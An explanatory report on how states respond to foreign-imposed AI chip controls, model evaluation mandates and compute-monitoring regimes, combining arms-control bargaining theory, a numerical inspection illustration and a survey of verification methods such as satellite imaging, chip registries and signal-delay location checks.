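# How states respond to AI evaluation and compute-monitoring regimes imposed from outside

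## What these regimes are and which states face them

AI evaluation and compute-monitoring regimes are rules that let an outside body test AI models or track the chips that train and run them. Governments write some of these rules for their own companies. Externally imposed rules come from another state, a foreign market or an international body, and a state that refuses them faces consequences.

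Governments respond very differently to such rules. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in third countries. Singapore stood to lose supplies for its data centres. A day later its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to facilitate American checks on how companies in his country use their chips, according to AFP's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

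### Chips, tests and thresholds

A large AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights step by step while processing enormous quantities of text, images or other data. The developer then runs the finished model to answer users' requests. Both stages require huge amounts of arithmetic and specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard account of the subject, estimates that an advanced model needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, in large data centres with fast networks, cooling and a heavy power supply. Running one copy of a model takes far less computation than training it, but serving all its users generally takes many times more than training did.

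Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through computing power, or "compute", largely because people can copy and send data, algorithms and trained model weights as files but cannot copy chips that way. Large clusters are also hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips from buyers, auditors can count chips and look up their speed, and very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

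Compute monitoring means tracking where AI chips are, who uses them, or what for. It usually starts with location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips, and can confirm that those chips are being used for something harmless, they can be confident that nobody is running a dangerous project in secret. But a customer can also use a chip over a network from another country without possessing it, which is known as remote access. Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, said in The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* that a chip's location is only half of what matters, because someone on the other side of the world may be using it. BIS had already, in January 2026, required applicants for certain chip export licences to list remote users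 with ties to China, Russia and six other places. What the chips are computing is harder to establish, and an operator has more reason to keep it private.

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a trained model can do and how it behaves. Testers give the model tasks, score the results and judge whether it has crossed some threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone planning to attack a power grid. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, names four areas for such tests: capabilities with both civilian and military uses, effects on society, the safety and security of the system, and loss of control, where operators can no longer reliably direct or stop the model. An evaluation mandate is a binding duty to let an outside body run the tests or see their results. A company that only reports results doesn't have to give outsiders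 access to its model, but independent testers need at least supervised access and perhaps, Belfield adds, the weights, which would give them a copy of the model itself.

Regulators want to test only the few models that might be dangerous. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training or release, so regulators use the amount of arithmetic done in training as a stand-in for capability. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Training a model with 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026).

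A FLOP threshold is the number of training operations above which a rule imposes extra duties on a developer, such as notifying the government, assessing risks or submitting to evaluation. In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard. The Biden administration used that figure in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule required an export licence for the weights of closed models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵.

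A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 30,000 chips a little over three months, if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer gets useful work out of 40% of that capacity. A run of that size occupies a large site for a long time, which is why limits on training and counts of chips tend to go together.

American export rules also set hardware thresholds, measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The November 2026 rule sets the threshold at 12 million TPP for each customer it covers, at one data centre or several linked ones, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* ("SI", for "super intelligence", has replaced "AI" in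 official American usage) puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. With 16-bit numbers and the same 40% as before, a cluster at that limit would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold is therefore far below the scale of a frontier training run, and the rule applies to customers who only want to train smaller models or run existing ones.

Counting compute is only a rough measure of danger, and it will probably become less accurate with time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three weaknesses: better algorithms may reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, some compute is scattered or untracked, and countries may learn to make their own chips. The first is consistent with Stanford HAI's report that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights), though parameter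 count does not measure training compute. If dangerous models come to need less compute, monitors will have to watch more and smaller sites. A state that accepts monitoring today therefore cannot be sure how much of its economy monitors will later want to inspect.

### Four routes of imposition

States most often impose these regimes through conditions on chip supply. A supplier state, one that controls the supply of advanced chips, sells them only to buyers who accept its terms. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence to give Chinese companies access above the TPP limit. The rule is extraterritorial, meaning it binds companies outside the state that made it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it covers non-American operators even after the exporter has handed over the chips. BIS also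 puts pressure on governments in the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), by committing to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and to consider import restrictions or new licence requirements against them.

Some regimes make access to a market's customers conditional on compliance. The EU's AI Act requires a developer from any country that offers a very large general-purpose model in the Union to evaluate it, among other duties. A developer that refuses loses European sales, which affects its home government only indirectly.

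A multilateral treaty would rest on consent, at least formally. Belfield sketches an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. No such agency exists. He pairs it with a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would bar states outside the agency's system from importing advanced chips. This would make the treaty much like a condition on supply, since a state could stay out only by giving up those imports.

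An agreement between great powers could affect third states that had no say in it. According to customs data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so an agreement between those two alone would cover more than four fifths of it. They have made no such agreement on monitoring. The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose text the United States and the Soviet Union largely settled between themselves.

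### Five positions a state can occupy

A government's view of what most endangers its country tends to follow from the country's position in the chip trade.

The United States is the main supplier, while Taiwan and the Netherlands control parts of the supply chain needed to make any advanced chip. A supplier fears that a rival will use the supplier's own technology against it. BIS expects foreign adversaries with enough computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. In enforcing their controls, suppliers therefore worry about remote access and about diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country not authorised to have them.

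The supplier's rival, currently China, risks depending on a hostile source and suspects that the supplier means to hold it back. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. With a gap this wide, China has difficulty separating a request to monitor chips from the campaign to deny it chips, whatever the request contains.

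A host state, such as Singapore or Malaysia, has data centres on its territory that run on foreign chips. It most fears losing the chip supply, and with it the investment and reputation that brought the data centres there. Wong spoke of Singapore's reputation as a "trusted business hub". Chinese customers may also be an important part of the business, so a host can lose by complying as well as by refusing.

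Allies with their own AI developers share many of the supplier's worries about its rivals, but they also depend on the supplier. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters by May 2025, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement, covering every foreign person regardless of country, on a model from the American company Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called this unprecedented. The November rule had a similar side effect. Chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for its "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless they already hold a separate approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Such allies have reason to worry about sudden policy changes in Washington, even when they agree with the purpose of the controls.

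Most countries have little compute. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports a division of countries, based on a census of public cloud providers, into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. Governments in the last two groups seldom treat catastrophic risk as their main concern. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo on a June 2026 workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, says that middle powers and emerging economies worry about dependence, extraction of their resources and data, and political subordination. Rogue AI agents and engineered pathogens seem remote by comparison. When Washington blocked access to Anthropic's model, foreign observers talked mainly about an American "kill switch" and much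 less about what the model could do. The memo summarizes the views of experts, not governments, but if it is right, appeals to shared danger will do little to win these countries' support for an inspection regime.

A state can hold several of these positions at once, and how a regime is imposed affects which one applies. The United States is the supplier under its own chip rules, but under the EU's AI Act its companies must answer to a foreign regulator. The Netherlands supplies chipmakers with machines they cannot get elsewhere, and it is also a member of the EU. The United Arab Emirates hosts American chips and develops its own models.

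### A scale of response

Governments rarely just accept or reject. Their conduct falls into six types, here in rough order from rejection to full acceptance.

| Response | What the state does |
|---|---|
| Open refusal | Rejects the demand, keeps inspectors out or withholds information, and bears the cost |
| Countermeasures | Imposes costs in return, such as trade restrictions or laws that forbid its companies to comply |
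| Formal compliance with evasion | Accepts the rule on paper while it, or companies it does not restrain, gets around the rule |
| Bargaining for exemptions | Cooperates, and negotiates for lighter terms or assured supply |
| Compliance | Does what the rule asks because an outside party asks it |
| Adoption as domestic law | Makes the rule its own and enforces it with its own officials |

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures only if Washington persisted. Such a threat does not yet count as a countermeasure. Evasion is the hardest type of response to identify because the people who evade are usually traders. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a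 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers use abroad, and it does not show what any government along the smuggling routes knew or permitted.

Singapore shows that one state can be at two points on the scale. It complied in June 2025 by letting American officials carry out an end-use check (a visit to confirm that the location and use of goods match what the buyer declared) at the data centre company Megaspeed. By November 2026 it was also bargaining for "trusted access" to American technology, as The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reported. It stopped short of adoption, with Wong telling reporters that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls.

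### Why the evidence is indirect

No treaty lets international inspectors examine AI models or data centres, so there are no cases of a state accepting or rejecting such an inspection, and the evidence has to be indirect. Formal theory can explain why a state might turn down an inspection that would benefit it, but not how often this happens. Technical studies show what monitoring and evaluation would expose. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections provide decades of evidence about how states behave, but the materials inspected differ from chips in important ways. Governments have also responded to American chip controls and European duties on AI models, but export licences serve primarily to deny access, and some of the responses are only weeks old. Official statements are easy to make, and a government that expects to negotiate has reason to overstate its objections. Legal analysis can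 show which of those objections have a basis in existing law, but not whether a government would act on them.

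## Theory: why a state may refuse inspection it would benefit from

Two rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons while keeping the same balance of power, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, cannot fully account for this, because a state that intends to comply can prove it by admitting inspectors. The paper attributes the problem to the risk that inspectors who come to check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A state that would gain from an agreement, and has no plan to cheat on it, may therefore still keep inspectors out.

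### Assurance against exposure

Coe and Vaynman model this as a bargaining game between two states, A and B, that are dividing a set of disputed issues. Only B can arm and only A monitors, though they show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both states can arm. In each round, A either takes a costly step against B, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up, or offers a division of the issues. B chooses whether to open up to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses whether to invest in arms. Investing is costly for B and succeeds only some of the time. A then receives a signal that may fail to reveal an investment but never falsely indicates one.

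Opening up to inspection makes the signal more reliable. It may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, and the main result depends on this assumption.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either puts up with it or responds at some cost. With a deal, B must expect to lose by cheating. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches an investment that has not yet succeeded. Covert arming does not pay B if

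δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that an investment succeeds in a given round, k is its cost, and δ is the weight B puts on the next round relative to this one. S is the surplus the deal creates, which A can offer B as a reward and withdraw if B cheats. G is how much better B does with the new arms than under A's punishment. The bracketed term is the chance that A finds out, either through the signal or because everyone knows the new weapons exist. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. τ has to be higher when B could gain more, or gain faster, by cheating.

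The security requirement sets an upper limit on τ. If A learns too much from inspections, it will do better by attacking or out-arming B than by keeping the deal, and B, foreseeing this, will refuse them. Inspections can support a deal only if the lowest τ that deters B from cheating is no higher than the highest τ that A would not exploit. If satellites and spies already give A a high enough τ, the deal needs no inspections.

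In the model, distrust alone never prevents an agreement. If monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, B could open up until detection was nearly certain and lose nothing by doing so. Some deal would therefore always exist, however tempting it was to cheat.

That result assumes that B is able to give inspectors enough access. Coe and Vaynman reason that inspectors allowed into any place at any time would be sure to catch a violation. This is plausible for factories and missile bases, but less so for a training run that B's companies could carry out on rented chips in another country, where B has no authority to let inspectors in.

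Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence is persuasive on some points. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build in the open and spies could count them. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused them. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Ministers especially worried that France would discover how little a British guarantee of its security was worth. So Britain, which had no forbidden weapons to conceal, was hiding its weakness, partly from a friendly country. Coe and Vaynman similarly read Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before 2003 as an attempt to protect Saddam Hussein from a coup.

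Their cases cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has arisen in very large arms races. The cases don't establish how often it was decisive, because officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also complain about spying.

### Where AI compute falls

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains how severe the trade-off is for a given technology by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, whether the two uses follow the same development path, where and how people deploy the technology, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. When distinguishability is low, inspectors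 must look more closely, and if integration is also high, they see more secrets in the process.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some over several periods, and compared attempts to control them. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, but the technology is isolated from most other military activity, and states accepted intrusive inspections of it. Warships and aircraft are widely used but easy to recognise, and states relied on their own intelligence or on restricted visits to monitor them. The worst combination is a technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely used, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, recent drones, space systems since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, only biological weapons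 are covered by a treaty, which has no verification system.

Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data because they judged that states would gain little from limiting them jointly. The data therefore do not include AI chips, and placing AI compute on their scheme is an inference.

Military and civilian uses of AI computing are hard to distinguish. A large data centre is easy to find, but the same halls, chips and software can train a chatbot or a system for military planning, and the operator can switch between them by loading a different job. An American official said in 1967 that outsiders could often locate a nuclear facility but could not usually tell what went on inside without inspecting it. The same is true of data centres, and switching their use doesn't require the time an enrichment plant needs to accumulate material for a bomb.

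Integration is also high. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence site War on the Rocks, notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking only whether a training run had stayed below a threshold might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges".

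This seems too strong a claim to make about every possible rule. Inspectors can check a rule about how many chips a site holds by counting them, as they would battleships, without judging what the chips are doing. A rule about the very largest training runs would affect a few expensive sites, while one that applies to a few hundred chips, as the American rule of November 2026 does, reaches much further into ordinary business. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, objects that the counting and capping used in arms control do not apply to AI because it is a general-purpose capability, and that the real competition is over inputs such as compute and energy. But compute is an input that can be counted. The objection works better as a warning that a cap on compute also limits everything else a country wants to do with it.

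Distinguishability can change, too. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, and a proposed missile freeze failed because the United States wanted to inspect both. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and looked nothing like space launchers, and the two countries agreed to limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it more to the changes in the rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, AI developers could make inspection easier by keeping their largest training runs at separate sites, where inspectors would have less to search and would be less likely to see other work by accident.

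### An illustration in numbers

A small example shows how these forces combine. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured any of the quantities in it.

Suppose that an agreement is worth 10 to a state that keeps it. Cheating is worth 16 if nobody detects it and 0 if somebody does. Refusing to join is worth 0. Inspectors work at an intensity m between 0 and 1, which is also their chance of catching a cheat. Inspection has an exposure cost, the harm the state expects from what inspectors learn beyond the question of compliance, equal to L times m. (This is simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, where exposure matters because it tempts the other side to break the deal.)

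Leaving exposure aside, an honest state gets 10 and a cheat can expect 16(1 − m), so a state does at least as well by being honest when 10 ≥ 16(1 − m), or m ≥ 0.375. The loss from exposure, Lm, doesn't affect this comparison because honest states and cheats both suffer it, but it does affect whether a state joins at all. The state joins when 10 − Lm ≥ 0, or m ≤ 10/L.

A state with L = 20 accepts inspection up to 0.5, so a deal is possible at any level from 0.375, the lowest that deters cheating, to 0.5. A state with L = 40 accepts inspection only up to 0.25. At that level it could expect 12 from cheating but only 10 from complying, so the other side has no reason to trust the agreement. No deal is possible, even though the second state values the agreement exactly as much as the first and may be just as honest.

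Several changes could lead the L = 40 state to accept inspection. Better instruments might double the chance of detection to 2m without exposing more of the state's secrets. The least inspection that deters cheating then falls to 0.1875, so any m from there to 0.25 both deters cheating and is acceptable to the state. A supplier state might also threaten to cut off chips worth 8 to any state that refuses inspection or is caught cheating. A cheat then expects 16(1 − m) − 8m, so deterrence needs only m ≥ 0.25, and the state accepts inspection if 10 − 40m ≥ −8, or m ≤ 0.45. The supplier could instead offer extra chips worth 8 to any state that joins and is not caught cheating, which gives the same range of m as the threat.

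| Case | Least inspection that deters cheating | Most the state accepts | State's net gain if it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 20 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 to 2.5 |
| L = 40 | 0.375 | 0.25 | No deal |
| L = 40, detection doubled | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 to 2.5 |
| L = 40, refusal or detection costs 8 | 0.25 | 0.45 | −8 to 0 |
| L = 40, compliance earns an extra 8 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 to 8 |

All the states that sign admit inspectors and obey the rules, but they would behave differently if circumstances changed. Suppose the threatened state settles for inspection at 0.35. It is 4 worse off than before anyone made the demand, and it stays only because exclusion would make it 8 worse off. If it finds another source of chips, so that exclusion would make it only 3 worse off, it will leave. The state that joined because of better instruments might settle at 0.2, where it is 2 better off than it would be outside,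 so a new chip supplier gives it no reason to leave.

Compliance alone is weak evidence that a government accepts a regime. Better evidence is how the government acts when refusing becomes less harmful to it, or whether it is spending money to make refusing less harmful. Whether a government sees a condition as a threat or a reward also depends partly on what it thinks it was already entitled to. A country that has always bought chips freely will probably see a new condition on sales as a threat.

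### Leaders, laggards and warning

So far we have assumed that the agreement is worth 10 to every state. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that discussions of arms control focus on the technical problem of proving compliance, and he takes up the prior question of why adversaries negotiate at all. In AI, how much a state gains from an agreement depends heavily on whether it is ahead.

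Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let a joint technical body monitor it. Neither would have to stop training. Each would know when the other was about to build something large, and could avoid an expensive emergency response to a surprise or a false rumour. He thinks such a bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last.

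A leader that expects its lead to become permanent values an agreement less, because warning would help the laggard respond in time, which the leader wants to prevent. In the illustration, suppose the leader has the lower exposure cost, L = 20, but values the agreement at only 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. It now accepts inspection only up to 0.2, while deterring it from cheating would take 0.75. No plausible improvement in privacy would close that gap.

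Some American statements fit this description. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Donald Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants companies to pace development so that safety measures can keep up, but also wants the United States and other democracies to stay ahead of China. According to a critique of the race in Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, winning might bring unassailable military dominance and coming second could mean annihilation. If governments believe this, a warning is very valuable to a state that is behind but may leave the leading state worse off.

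ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are only six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Because Chinese developers can halve the lead by imitation, it does not look permanent, which ought to make warning more attractive to Washington. But even a few months could be decisive if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly. ChinaTalk also argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, and perhaps without any agreement with China. If so, a leading state worried about safety needs inspections less than it might seem.

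A state that is ahead in one area of AI may not be ahead in all of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in AI tests and safeguards "far from guaranteed" and thinks both countries would gain by sharing breakthroughs. A government that would refuse warning about training runs might still want to see the other side's test methods.

Coe and Vaynman's model gives a reason to doubt that one side's lead prevents a deal. In their game the two sides can divide the disputed issues at any point, so a deal can preserve the leader's advantage and save both sides the cost of racing. They point out that even those who believe in superiority should want it at a lower cost. This works only if the laggard will sign. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready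 to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. If the leader will not accept parity and the laggard will not accept inferiority, no division is acceptable to both, and the assumption behind Coe and Vaynman's argument fails. A threat might still get the laggard to sign, but the deal would last only as long as the threat did.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the United States develop verification technology for use between parties that distrust each other, and also that it extend its lead over China, partly for leverage in negotiations. These goals are in tension. A longer lead might well bring China to negotiate, but it would also give Washington less to gain from an agreement and Beijing more reason to suspect the offer. That suspicion would have some basis, since *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that states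 have often pursued arms control for advantage as well as for stability or disarmament.

### Better analysis, for the inspector and for the spy

In the illustration, better instruments doubled detection without changing exposure. Daley doubts that detection will improve without also increasing exposure. Software that can find a prohibited training run in a set of compliance records can also use those records to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing base is. It can combine the records with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. The inspected state must also allow for what a rival's future systems will extract from data the rival stores today.

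Daley expects this to be self-reinforcing. A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it hands over. The other side grows more doubtful and asks for more access, which increases the first state's fear. He concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

The result depends on exposure per unit of detection. Doubling detection gives the L = 40 state the same ratio as the L = 20 state had, so the two have the same range of gains in the table. If exposure also rises by more than a third, to above about 53, the window closes again. A rise in exposure could therefore cancel the benefit for this state, as Daley worries, even if exposure grows no faster than detection. Exposure would have to grow faster than detection for better analysis to leave matters worse than before, and Daley offers no measurement to show that it does.

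Engineers may be able to limit what an inspector learns to what the inspector needs to know. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American negotiators devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. The counterpart for AI would be privacy-preserving verification, such as a cryptographic proof that shows a training run stayed under the threshold without disclosing the code or data. Daley accepts that, under stated assumptions, such a proof can limit what its own record reveals, and he cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. But he says nobody has shown that a whole monitoring regime could withstand a hostile state.

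The reply is strongest for declared chips and yes-or-no questions. It helps much less with the search for undeclared chips, because inspectors have to look in places where nobody has installed the protective equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them, and examine hardware by hand. That might well make unapproved training runs very hard to hide, but it meets only the transparency requirement, because the same access would show a rival's inspectors nearly everything a laboratory does.

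However, some of the exposure Daley describes exists without inspections, since a rival can already study satellite images and job advertisements. A government weighing an agreement should count only the exposure that inspectors' data would add. Better analysis of outside sources also raises the chance of detection without access, which makes inspections less necessary in Coe and Vaynman's model. Whether better analysis helps or hurts therefore depends on how much of the improvement comes from outside sources rather than from records that only the inspected state can provide.

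### Domestic politics, companies and status

These models treat each state as a single actor that knows what it stands to lose. Coe and Vaynman defend this simplification. They argue that domestic fights over arms control are difficult only because the trade-off is so severe that each state refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other's hawks.

Their own account of the 1987 treaty suggests that a change in who estimated the exposure cost also lowered it. Soviet leaders dropped their long-standing objection to inspections largely because they decided that the military was protecting its own waste and incompetence, and had little of strategic value to hide. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, adds that the required level of detection is also a political choice, as in the 1963 dispute over how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed. In the illustration,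 a detection level of 0.375 is enough. If a legislature insists on 0.6, even the L = 20 state will refuse, and opponents of the agreement will be able to blame the technology.

Most of the secrets in a frontier data centre belong to companies, whose interests can differ from their government's. A government might have L = 20 while its leading developer has L = 40. The government would then accept inspection at 0.4, and the company would lobby against anything above 0.25. Chemical manufacturers similarly pressed for limits on inspection to protect trade secrets during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention. A company may also be more open to inspection than its government. Amodei has proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators, but some governments might not want foreigners in that role. Companies also differ among themselves, since a cloud provider is protecting its customers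 while a laboratory is protecting its methods.

The payoffs leave out status. A government may object to being inspected by a rival, or to rules that the rival does not apply to itself, regardless of what the inspectors would see. In the illustration, this objection would subtract a fixed amount from the state's payoff at any level of m. If that amount is 4, the L = 20 state accepts inspection only up to m = 0.3, below the 0.375 that deters cheating, so no deal is possible. More discreet inspectors could offset some of this by lowering L, but they would not remove the grievance. Letting the state inspect its rival on the same terms might.

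## Technical studies: what monitoring and evaluation would reveal about a state

How much a state exposes by accepting monitoring depends on the method. A satellite photograph shows the outside of a building, while an inspector who repeats part of a company's training run may need its code and data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early catalogue, sorts ten methods by whose agreement each one needs. A government can use five without asking the state it suspects: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need the suspected state to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, need agreements that bind the main chip manufacturers. A country that imports its chips may have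 little say over these two, because the manufacturer can build them in before the chips arrive.

The table sets out the methods that matter most for states facing an outside regime, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it can establish | What else it exposes | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That a large data centre exists, and its rough size | Construction and expansion | Nobody's |
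| Electricity records | That a site draws a large, steady load | How busy the site is | The utility's, unless spies get the records |
| Chip registry | Who is supposed to hold which chips | Suppliers, customers, total capacity | Sellers and owners, and often the host state for resold chips |
| Signal-delay test | That a chip is within some distance of a known server | Rough location, and that the chip is running | Chip maker and owner |
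| Site inspection | That declared chips are present | Layout, security, other equipment | Operator and host state |
| Records of computation | That declared work accounts for the chips' time | Timing and scale of work, possibly code and data | Operator, customers and host state |
| Test on a trusted machine | How a particular model scores | The model's abilities, and its weights if security fails | Developer, and probably its government |

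### Satellites and electricity

Analysts find data centres from above mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worked out how this equipment becomes less distinctive as sites get smaller. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such a site would look unusual in the United States, where only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

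Koopmanschap and Barten rely here on one open-source study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records help a little. Wasil and colleagues suggest roughly estimating a site's computation from its energy use. Data centres draw much the same power day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady 10-megawatt load shows only that something large is operating. A determined state could also hide the load by putting the data centre inside a power plant, or hide the heat by pumping it into a large body of water. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

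Sales records are more useful for counting chips than for locating them. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million chips would still have no known owner after further tracing.

Satellite monitoring works only for large sites, so any rule that covers smaller ones needs the cooperation of the state, the chip owner or the manufacturer.

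### Registries and signal delays

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and declared location. It shows where chips should be, but the documents it relies on can be false. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that Nvidia's chips often pass through server builders, distributors and many small resellers, so a complete American registry would depend on foreign companies and governments to report resales.

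To check the registry's accuracy, Avellar and Grunewald propose that American officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A chip smuggled abroad would probably not get back in time. The burden on data centres would be small, since operators in one study of 1,056 chips already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. They suggest starting in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The method reveals almost nothing about what a data centre does, but a host government might still dislike a foreign embassy demanding private property at two days' notice.

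Location verification by signal delay avoids the shipping. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the landmark times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the chip's distance d from the landmark must satisfy

d ≤ ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply that reaches a landmark in Singapore after 2 milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

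Each landmark defines a circle that must contain the chip, so the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this to rented cloud chips, using public measurement servers as landmarks, and treats any claimed location outside the overlap as false. The method must also handle bad data about the landmarks. One of 169 landmarks reported a reply too fast to be possible from its registered position, and the software discarded it because it conflicted with the rest.

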